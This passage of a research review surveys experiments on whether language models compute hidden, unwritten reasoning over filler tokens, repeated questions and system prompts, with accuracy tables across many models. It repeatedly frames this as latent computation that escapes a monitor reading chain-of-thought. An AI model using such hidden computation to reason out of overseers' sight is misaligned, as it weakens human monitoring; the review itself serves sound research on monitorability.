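Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, so their order matters. Unlike a fixed row of dots in a prompt, these tokens carry up to six bits of information each, and they add serial depth because the model writes them itself. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes another method, Coconut, which feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input without choosing a token.

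Abstract tokens also give an overseer more warning than text already in a prompt, because a developer has to train a model to use them and anyone who reads the output can see them. A legal notice below a question needs no training and looks ordinary. On hard problems, abstract tokens didn't replace readable text. Qwen3-8B with abstract tokens still used 3,438 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, a maths contest, and at most 128 of them could be abstract.

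Ramji and colleagues also finetuned Qwen3-8B with ordinary pause tokens, and its MATH-500 score fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. They take this as confirmation that pauses don't work unless the model is pretrained with them. However, the original model wrote 1,205 tokens per problem, while the finetuned model used 142, of which 128 were pauses. The finetuned model therefore also lost nearly all its written working.

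### Reinforcement learning and imitation on Qwen3-235B

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues reported training runs on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters that had shown some benefit from filler in a narrow range of settings. They used reinforcement learning on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and evaluating longer arithmetic expressions. The model could choose its own filler before answering, such as counting numbers, colours or the words of the NATO alphabet, and it received a reward only if its answer was correct.

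The model soon came to use some kinds of filler much more than others. On multiplication, it settled on NATO words, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. On the longer expressions, its choice of filler was still changing late in training. The updates acted directly only on the answer tokens, so they could influence the choice of filler only indirectly.

These preferences didn't bring a lasting benefit. In a test on 10,000 multiplication problems, a trained model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% when given random numbers as filler and 73.30% when it wrote the random numbers itself. Neither difference is statistically significant. The preferred fillers also weren't the most useful. After 114 steps of training on multiplication, NATO words lowered accuracy by 1.7 points while counting raised it by 2.0, though differences this small could be noise.

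Filler raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by about one point. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model uses filler to explore several candidate answers internally, but have no direct evidence. If filler only made the model's answers more varied, that would be enough to produce the same result.

They also tried supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler, produced the examples, each a row of counting numbers or dots followed by an answer. They varied the type of filler, which tokens the training corrected, and whether to include only problems that Claude had solved. In every version, Qwen3-235B became more accurate but gained nothing extra from filler.

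The fixed rows of numbers contain no record of what Claude computed while processing them. Qwen3-235B could learn to copy the numbers and give better answers without learning the computation in between. A written chain of thought is easier to imitate because the intermediate results are in the text.

### Why some models can do it without training

Greenblatt's six-point gain with Claude Opus 4.5 required no training on filler, possibly because ordinary pretraining already teaches models to use it. Pfau and colleagues point out that any string that takes little work to produce can act as filler if it comes before something harder. In a company report, for example, a stock phrase may come just before a total. When the model gets the total wrong, training also adjusts what it computed during the phrase, because the later position reads from the earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues cite studies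 showing that models compute things at one token that help predict tokens several places later.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Goyal and colleagues' 1B model also trained on ordinary text and gained nothing from full stops. They suggest that standard pretraining makes models "quick", or biased towards answering immediately, and that small models may also lack the parameters to do many different computations at the extra positions. The large gain on SQuAD disappeared in their 130M model, which supports the second idea. Two model sizes are weak evidence, though, and Qwen3-235B shows that size alone doesn't guarantee a reliable benefit.

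Pfau and colleagues expected large models to learn to use filler if natural text contained enough problems that split into parallel parts and enough examples of solving them that way. They doubted that integer addition was rich enough to benefit. Yet Kimi K2 improved with filler on questions that require recalling two numbers and adding them. Pretraining teaches a model to recall each fact separately, so the model may not need examples of solving the whole question in parallel.

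The failed training runs may also have been too short or used the wrong reward. The multiplication run used about 117,000 answers over 114 steps, while Goyal and colleagues' pretraining included roughly 20 billion pause tokens. The reward also didn't depend on using the filler. In the multiplication run, accuracy without filler or solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, so the model could earn more reward just by getting better at answering immediately.

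Some of the gains may not come from computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues separately tested Qwen3-235B, which they had not trained to use filler, on multiplication problems with no solved examples. Adding counting numbers as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text, including the question, so that gain can't have come from work on the problem at those positions.

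If most of Qwen3-235B's gains are of this kind, the model may have been doing little hidden calculation that training could strengthen. Its failure to improve would then be weak evidence about models such as Claude Opus 4.5, and wouldn't cast doubt on the intermediate results that Brauer and colleagues recovered from filler positions on other tasks.

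## Experiments that put meaningless text after the question

Researchers can also look for hidden computation in a model that has already been trained. They add the same meaningless text to every question and compare the model's scores with and without it. This takes little compute and works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Scores have risen by up to 30 percentage points and fallen by up to 90, but some of the most extreme figures have little to do with hidden computation.

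### The null results of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, to find out why models do better when they write out their reasoning. The written steps might matter, or the longer text might just give the model more room to compute. The researchers replaced each chain of thought with filler tokens, each a space followed by three periods. They varied the filler in steps of five tokens, from zero up to the length of the longest chain of thought sampled for the question. The filler didn't help Anthropic's Claude, so the extra room alone couldn't explain why written reasoning helped.

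GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler in similar tests that year. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had to write the filler themselves and often got it wrong, for example by skipping a number when counting to 20. GPT-4's score on GSM8k rose by about 10 points, but it didn't improve on number sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors showed no clear trend.

### Greenblatt's tests of 17 models

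Two years later, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that many stronger models do benefit. Greenblatt's prompts contained 10 solved examples, an instruction to reply with just a number, and a statement that filler tokens after the problem would give the model extra space to process the problem. A line of counting numbers followed the problem. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with its answer. Other companies' models didn't allow this, so he put the word at the end of the prompt instead.

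Greenblatt used two sets of problems. One contained 907 mostly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for US middle-school students. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). He avoided better-known collections because Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorized them. The other set contained computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99.

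The table shows Opus 4.5's accuracy, in percent, for different lengths of filler.

| Filler counts up to | No filler | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 45.2 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Arithmetic | 46.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 55.5 | not tested |

Counting to 30 was enough for most of the gain, and very long counts began to lower accuracy. The rise from 45.2% to 51.0% is a net gain of about 53 problems. Greenblatt compared the results problem by problem and found that, if filler had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in ten million (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷).

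He then tested other models with one filler length per dataset. These are some of the results, again in percent.

| Model | Competition, no filler | Competition, count to 300 | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.5 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
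| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Eight of the 17 models improved significantly on the competition problems (p < 0.05), and five did on arithmetic. Two of the eight, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3, only just passed the threshold, and one or two of the 34 comparisons should pass it by chance. None of Anthropic's small Haiku models gained on either dataset, and neither did GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1.

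Models that did well without filler were generally the ones that gained from it, and Greenblatt thinks the ability to use filler grows fairly smoothly with a model's general capability. But how well a model answers immediately doesn't fully explain how much it gains from filler. Qwen3-235B started slightly ahead of Sonnet 4 on the competition problems but gained about one point, while Sonnet 4 gained five.

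With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's score on arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. The drop is much too large to be chance, and Greenblatt doesn't explain it. The same model gained seven points from filler on the competition problems. It also did better on arithmetic when the prompt repeated the problem, so a longer prompt alone didn't cause the drop.

Greenblatt cautions that filler may help only with arithmetic, since most of the competition problems involve it. His January 2026 study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, is evidence against this. It used questions that chain facts together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, so this question takes two steps, or hops. Filler that counted to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, according to the summary by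 Brauer and colleagues. Skill at these questions doesn't closely follow skill at maths. Greenblatt found that Opus 4 answered 31% of two-hop and 7% of three-hop questions, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

### Four tasks with known intermediate steps

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks where they knew which intermediate values a model needed, so they could later look for those values inside the network. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table gives accuracy without filler and with the best filler they report for each task.

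| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon? | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Which letter ends the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state? | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

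The example in the last row is simplified. The real prompts also define variables that don't affect the answer, so the model has to pick out the right ones. Kimi K2 did worse than DeepSeek V3 on the original task, so it got an easier version with smaller constants and every multiplier equal to 2, which means the two models' scores on that task aren't comparable.

Filler changed which two-fact questions DeepSeek V3 got right, as well as how many. With counting numbers as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, but enough others went from right to wrong that the net gain was small.

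Filler helped most on the equations, even though they are a serial task and looking up two atomic numbers is a parallel one. The gain on the equations was about ten times the gain on the lookups for DeepSeek V3, and twice the gain for Kimi K2. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the equations' chains of steps fit within the models' layers, but it means that whether a short problem is parallel or serial is a poor guide to how much filler will help.

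Accuracy rose with the length of the filler, levelled off, and fell at very long lengths. On the one-fact questions, dots, counting numbers and the alphabet all raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy to about 72%, at lengths of 100 to 500. With scrambled numbers or letters, accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower. Scrambling doesn't reduce the number of positions, so that number can't be the only thing that matters. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler must not disrupt the model, but that its exact content matters little.

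The effect isn't universal among large open-weight models. Qwen3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the letter questions and gained nothing on addition.

### Filler that the model writes itself

Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. When this reasoning was suppressed, adding filler to the prompt raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on the two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on the equations.

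Brauer and colleagues also had the model write its own filler before solving the equations. It followed the required format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In most of the others it skipped the filler and answered immediately, and in about 1% it reasoned in words. Among attempts that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. These figures could be somewhat biased, because the model may have been more likely to follow the format on some problems than on others.

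Baherwani and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the repeated word "pause" as filler, either supplied in the prompt or written by the model. On four-digit multiplication, accuracy was 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with supplied filler and 82.0% when the model wrote it. On arithmetic, the figures were 45.8%, 52.5% and 53.5%. It made little difference whether the filler was supplied or written by the model, as expected if the benefit comes from the extra positions.

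### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

In the same study, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's. The filler was a count from 1 to 100, which takes about 200 tokens, and each prompt included 10 solved examples. The table gives accuracy without filler in percent, then the change with filler in percentage points.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Change |
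|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 | −2.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
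| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |

On arithmetic, only the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than three points. More models gained on multiplication. With 1,000 problems per test, losses of two or three points could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 already gets almost everything right without filler, so these tasks can't show whether filler helps it.

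The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 isn't reliable. The asterisks mark models for which the researchers couldn't supply the first word of the reply. These models sometimes wrote out their reasoning despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded those responses. When asked to write counting numbers, Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. Models tend to write out their reasoning on harder problems, so the remaining responses come mostly from easier ones.

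The reported margin of error fits this explanation. If the margins are single standard errors, as their size for other models suggests, a margin of 3.1 points at 91.7% accuracy implies a sample of about 80 responses. By the same calculation, the score without filler comes from about 410 responses. The two scores therefore cover different sets of problems, and the difference between them is weak evidence of filler's effect. The paper's abstract gives 13 points as the largest improvement.

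Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, US states, animals, Latin placeholder text and random characters. Nearly all helped Opus 4.5, and none lowered its score. Counting helped the most. Random characters helped on arithmetic but not on multiplication.

For Qwen3-235B, the best filler on multiplication depended on whether the prompt included solved examples. With no examples (a zero-shot prompt), NATO alphabet words and Latin placeholder text helped, while digits of pi and random numbers hurt. With 10 examples, the ranking of fillers reversed.

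Much of this reversal happens because the harmful kinds of filler stop doing harm. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the effects across the 17 kinds fell from 5.2 points with no examples to 1.2 points with 10 examples, where the average gain was 0.8 points. The examples contain the same filler, so they show the model that a row of random numbers is a normal part of the prompt and that an answer comes next. Because the effects then differ by only a point or two, the ranking of the kinds matters much less.

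### Smaller models and multiple-choice questions

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge and science questions. They added between 16 and 8,192 copies of a single character, such as a space, a dash or a line break, just before the word "Answer:". They took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

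The smallest model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, gained the most. The best filler raised its accuracy by 12.4 points, and 64 spaces raised its score on the science questions from 42.7% to 53.0%. Llama 3.1 8B gained up to about 2.5 points from spaces on each test, and Qwen2.5 32B gained about a quarter of a point at most. Gemma 3 4B did worse on the general-knowledge questions with every number of spaces tested.

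Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit most because the extra positions make up for having fewer parameters. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's results, where weaker models gained nothing. Many general-knowledge questions depend on whether the model learned a particular fact in training, and adding spaces can't supply a missing fact. SmolLM2 also scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Filler could have raised its score by weakening a bias toward certain answer letters, without any extra reasoning about the question.

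With 2,048 spaces as filler, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the general-knowledge questions fell from 65.0% to 32.5%, and with 8,192 it fell to chance. Placing the filler after "Answer:" also sharply lowered scores on maths problems, because a model tends to predict another space after a long row of them.

Jang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-2 13B, through its training. For most of pretraining, 64 line breaks lowered its score on the science questions. The filler began to help slightly near the end of pretraining, and it added about one point throughout the instruction training that followed. Ordinary training can therefore change how a model responds to filler, but a one-point gain doesn't show that the model learned to use the filler to compute.

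### Does a higher score mean hidden computation?

Greenblatt tells the model in the prompt that it will have extra space to process the problem, but the filler numbers themselves caused the gain. Greenblatt tested this by giving Opus 4.5 the competition problems with different wordings. With filler, the model scored 50.4% without that sentence and 51.1% when Greenblatt called the numbers "distractor tokens". When Greenblatt promised filler but didn't include any, it scored only 45.8%, close to the 45.2% it gets normally.

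A change in answer format can affect accuracy much more than any plausible amount of extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, where it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler. With a list of animals as filler, it solved none, because it produced long outputs instead of short answers. Even filler made of one quarter animal names and three quarters Fibonacci numbers caused this change.

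Filler could also raise a score by making the model format its answers more consistently. Supplying the word "Answer:" removes most of this effect, and so does scoring only the answer letters, as Jang and colleagues did on their multiple-choice tests. Neither method rules out subtler changes in behaviour. Baherwani and colleagues sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, so filler could raise the score by increasing the probability of the model's first choice, without changing that choice.

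Discarding responses that contain written reasoning can also create much of the apparent gain from filler. In one test of Opus 4.5 on arithmetic, 61% of the responses contained written reasoning, and accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When Baherwani and colleagues instead supplied the start of the answer, written reasoning almost disappeared and accuracy was 57–58%. Accuracy without filler was 45.8%, so the apparent gain was about 22 points when responses were discarded and 11 or 12 when the start of the answer was supplied, which means selection accounts for roughly half of the larger gain.

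Solved examples also complicate the comparison. In the filler condition they usually contain filler too, so the model sees different worked solutions as well as extra tokens after the question. Brauer and colleagues point out that their prompts have the same structure in every condition, while the gain changes with the length and order of the filler. The examples may be necessary for the effect, but they can't fully explain it.

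Extra tokens also shift the positions of later tokens and take a share of the model's attention. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* that these effects alone can improve answers. They placed long rows of characters such as slashes before the question, where the model can't use the extra positions to process it. Six models gained between 0.3 and 2.6 points on MATH-500, averaged over five runs.

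Their explanation begins with the first layer's attention. A row of identical tokens takes some weight away from the meaningful text, and because the tokens all have nearly the same value vector, together they add roughly the same vector everywhere. For each meaningful token, the result is approximately

new attention output = λ × old attention output + constant

where λ is a number below 1. Shi and colleagues calculate that this leaves fewer values close to zero inside the first layer's MLP. They suggest that this strengthens the signal from digits and operators, which have an unusually large share of near-zero values.

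They then changed those near-zero values directly, with no extra tokens in the prompt. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0% normally, 44.9% with meaningless tokens and 45.8% with the direct change. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 72.4%, 75.0% and 73.4%. A small disturbance inside the network can therefore produce gains of this size without adding any positions. But the models in these tests could write out their working, so the results may not apply when a model must answer immediately.

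The mechanism can also do less when filler comes after the question. Later tokens can't change the vectors at the question's positions, so they can't strengthen its digits and operators. They can affect only the filler and the few tokens between it and the answer. On multiplication, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points from pauses after the question and 1.6 from pauses before it, as we would expect if the model used the pauses to work on the question.

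The larger gains, such as Opus 4.5's on arithmetic and DeepSeek V3's on systems of equations, are therefore most likely due to computation on the question. This explanation is much less certain for gains of one to four points. Filler still helped Qwen3-235B on zero-shot multiplication when the filler positions couldn't attend to the question. Accuracy scores can't settle these cases, but measurements inside the network can test them more directly.

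### Why studies disagree about the same model family

Studies that use the same task and filler mostly agree. Greenblatt and Baherwani et al. each gave models 10 solved examples and asked them to evaluate arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, using a count to 100 as filler. With the filler, Opus 4.5 gained 11.9 points in Greenblatt's study and 11.2 in Baherwani et al.'s. Sonnet 4.5 gained 5.7 and 8.7, and Qwen3-235B lost 1.2 and 1.3.

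The studies disagree mostly because they use different tasks. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on systems of equations in one July 2026 study and lost 0.6 on arithmetic expressions in the other. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations but only 1.3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic. The arithmetic expressions are longer and often involve large products, and without filler both models score lower on them than on the equations. Filler seems to help most with problems that a model can almost solve. It does little when the model is far from a solution, and it can't help when the model already gets everything right.

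Models in the same family can also respond very differently to filler. On similar arithmetic, Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points while Gemini 3 Pro lost 21.4. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Opus 4 but gained nothing where Opus 4 gained seven or eight points. The Claude models that did not benefit from filler in 2023 were weaker than both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4, so those null results don't conflict with the later gains.

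The choice of filler length favours some model families over others. Greenblatt picked the lengths for his comparison of 17 models after trying several on Anthropic's models. A length that suits Claude may be too long or too short for GPT or Qwen, so a null result at one length is weak evidence that a model can't use filler. Reporting only the best result from many lengths and filler characters, as with SmolLM2's 12.4-point gain, overstates the benefit because some of the gain will be luck.

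Scores also depend on how a company or researcher runs the model. Without filler, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems on Baherwani and colleagues' machines and 99.3% of the same problems through a commercial service. Within their study, Qwen3-235B's zero-shot score on multiplication was 57.3% in one set of runs and about 42% in another. Counting filler added 3.6 points in the first set and between 5 and 9 in the second.

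## Repeated questions, system prompts and retrieved documents

Many real prompts contain standing instructions, legal notices, quoted emails, search results or a second copy of the question, though few contain a count from 1 to 300. Any of this ordinary text could act as filler if it comes after the question. Unlike dots, it also has a meaning, which can help or hurt the model's performance.

### Asking the question twice

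In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent each prompt to the model twice in a row. They tested seven models in February and March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. In the main tests, they asked the models not to reason before answering.

They used five standard benchmarks of science, general knowledge and maths, plus two list tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question before the answer options and once with the options first. That makes 10 tests per model and 70 in all. Repetition significantly improved the score in 47 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant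 declines.

Repeating the prompt helped most on list tasks. In one, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% of these right with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. In the first copy, the model processes all 50 names before it reaches the question. By the time it reaches the 25th name in the second copy, it has already processed the question, so it can identify that name as the answer. For the same reason, repetition helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question.

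In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested prompts with more copies of each problem, using the same problems as in the filler tests. These are Claude Opus 4.5's percentage scores when it had to answer immediately.

| Copies of the problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 46.2 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Competition problems | 45.2 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 51.5 | not tested |

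One extra copy gave well over half of the total gain on both sets. Using as many as 40 copies of an arithmetic problem did almost no harm.

Real prompts also contain repeated text. An email reply often quotes the message it answers, and *When More Becomes Less* (2026) points out that retrieval systems often collect passages about the same thing, which makes exact and near-exact copies more likely.

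### A second reading or extra room?

Repeating a question adds positions after it, as filler does, and also lets the early words in the second copy attend to the later words in the first. Comparing repeated text with filler of the same length helps separate these two effects.

Leviathan and colleagues made this comparison by padding each prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version. The full stops didn't improve performance, so for these models the gain came from the second reading. The prompt told the models to ignore the full stops as irrelevant, which may have discouraged the models from using them. But Opus 4.5 gained just as much when Greenblatt called the filler "distractor tokens", so this wording may not matter much. A bigger limitation is that some of these models seem unable to use filler at all. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku also gained nothing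 from filler made of counting numbers.

Stronger models give a different picture. The table shows Greenblatt's results on arithmetic, in percent.

| Model | Problem only | Count to 100 | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
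| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |

Opus 4.5 gained 13.0 points from repeating the problem and 11.9 from filler numbers unrelated to it. The simplest explanation is that most of its gain from repetition comes from the extra positions. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repetition but only 1.2 from filler, which suggests that its gain depends on the words of the problem. The comparison is of little use for Gemini 3 Pro, because filler sharply lowered its score for unknown reasons.

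Greenblatt thinks models start to benefit from repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability, while the benefit from filler grows more gradually until it is about as large. This may be because a repeated number already provides relevant content at its position, whereas at a filler dot the model must first fetch that content through attention.

Comparing two copies with three doesn't settle the question. Every word in the second copy can attend to the whole problem, so a third copy shouldn't help if visibility is all that matters, yet Opus 4.5 gained another 3.4 points on arithmetic from it. But Leviathan and colleagues found that a third copy often helped a great deal on the list tasks too, in models that full stops didn't help. A third copy may improve on the second because its words can attend to vectors that already reflect the whole prompt.

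*PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeats only part of the prompt. It appends the roughly 15% of tokens that are hardest to predict from the text before them, with a note telling the model to pay attention to them. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with a full second copy and 68.3% with the selected tokens. In a separate comparison on science questions, randomly chosen tokens helped much less, so the gain didn't come just from having more positions. However, the model was small and could write up to 1,000 tokens before finishing its answer (3,000 on school maths), so the result is little evidence of what a large model can do without writing out its reasoning.

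Full repetition can also lower scores. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's score from 62.5% to 60.3% and Gemma 4 E4B's from 74.0% to 72.9%.

Repeating only the question seems to do little when a model must find the answer in a passage. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models 500 questions from each of three datasets, stating each question one, three or five times. No difference was statistically significant. The largest gain was six points, for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, and DeepSeek V3 never improved. With samples this size, the tests could have missed real gains of two or three points.

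The second-reading explanation doesn't easily account for one of their results. When they put the question both before and after the passage, every word of the passage could attend to the question, but scores hardly changed. Finding a sentence in a passage may not need a second reading the way counting to the 25th name does. The explanation better fits tasks that require a judgment about every word. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues found in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* that repeating a text helps models label its individual words, where the right label can depend on what comes later.

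### Repetition when the model can reason in writing

Most of the benefit of repeating the prompt disappears when the model can write out its reasoning. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in five of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. The researchers had expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt, which already gives them a second reading.

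In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues studied reasoning models' habit of restating the question without being told to. They found that the restatement changes what the model attends to in its middle layers when it answers. They interpret this as refocusing on the problem, and report that training models to restate the question first improves their maths scores.

An earlier study, *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2024), found a more consistent benefit from giving models the question twice in the prompt, a method called RE2. RE2 improved reasoning in all but a few of 112 experiments on 14 datasets, and the exceptions involved ChatGPT. It also worked in combination with chain-of-thought prompting. The two results may differ because newer models restate questions on their own more often, but neither study tested this explanation.

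A restatement in the model's output is much less of a problem for a monitor than a repeated prompt, because the monitor can read the restatement and the steps that follow. Repeated text in a prompt matters most when the model answers or acts without writing anything first.

### System prompts and other text before the question

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer puts before the user's first message. Filler placed there gave little or no gain in the tests by Brauer and colleagues and by Baherwani and colleagues.

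Both studies used artificial filler in these tests, not a working assistant's instructions, so they don't directly measure the effect of a real system prompt. A real system prompt can change an answer in at least three other ways.

The most obvious way a prompt can affect a model's score is by setting the format of the answer. An instruction to reply with just a number can stop the model from writing out its reasoning, which may lower its score by far more than filler could raise it.

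A system prompt also takes up attention. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the position that produces the answer gave about 70–90% of its attention to the system prompt and the solved examples, whether or not the prompt contained filler, leaving little for the question and anything after it. A large share of attention doesn't prove that the text is useful, because models often put spare attention on early positions that contribute little, which researchers call attention sinks.

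Finally, the model could use the system prompt to prepare results that many questions might need. Suppose a shop's system prompt says that delivery costs £4 for the first kilogram and £2 for each further kilogram. As the model processes the instructions that follow, it could work out the cost of 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilograms. When a customer asks about a 4-kilogram parcel, the model could then look up £10 instead of calculating it. The preparation would be the same for every customer.

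### Do models compute ahead?

Whether a model does this depends on whether training teaches it to compute things before it needs them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared two reasons why the vectors at one token help a model predict later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something now only because it will be useful later. The other is breadcrumbs, in which whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

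In normal training, an error at token 50 also adjusts what the model computes at token 10. Wu and colleagues trained some models, which they call myopic, so that the error at each position adjusted only the computation at that position. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward preparing for later tokens. If a normal model does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching probably accounts for the difference.

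They first tested this on an artificial task where preparation helps. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but it can easily compute one sine at each position as the number arrives and add them up when needed.

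The normal model learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave each sine only about a 10% chance of ever being needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Wu and colleagues found the individual sines in the normal model's vectors after the first layer, as expected if it was computing them in advance.

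Ordinary text gave much weaker evidence of preparation. With the GPT-2 architecture at 124 million parameters, the prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 for the normal model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a model that couldn't read from earlier positions at all. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so most of that benefit came from breadcrumbs. In a second set of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. Current frontier models are far larger, so they may pre-cache a good deal more, but that is an extrapolation.

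The task also affects how far ahead a model prepares. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on strings from a simple grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network kept information about tokens much further ahead.

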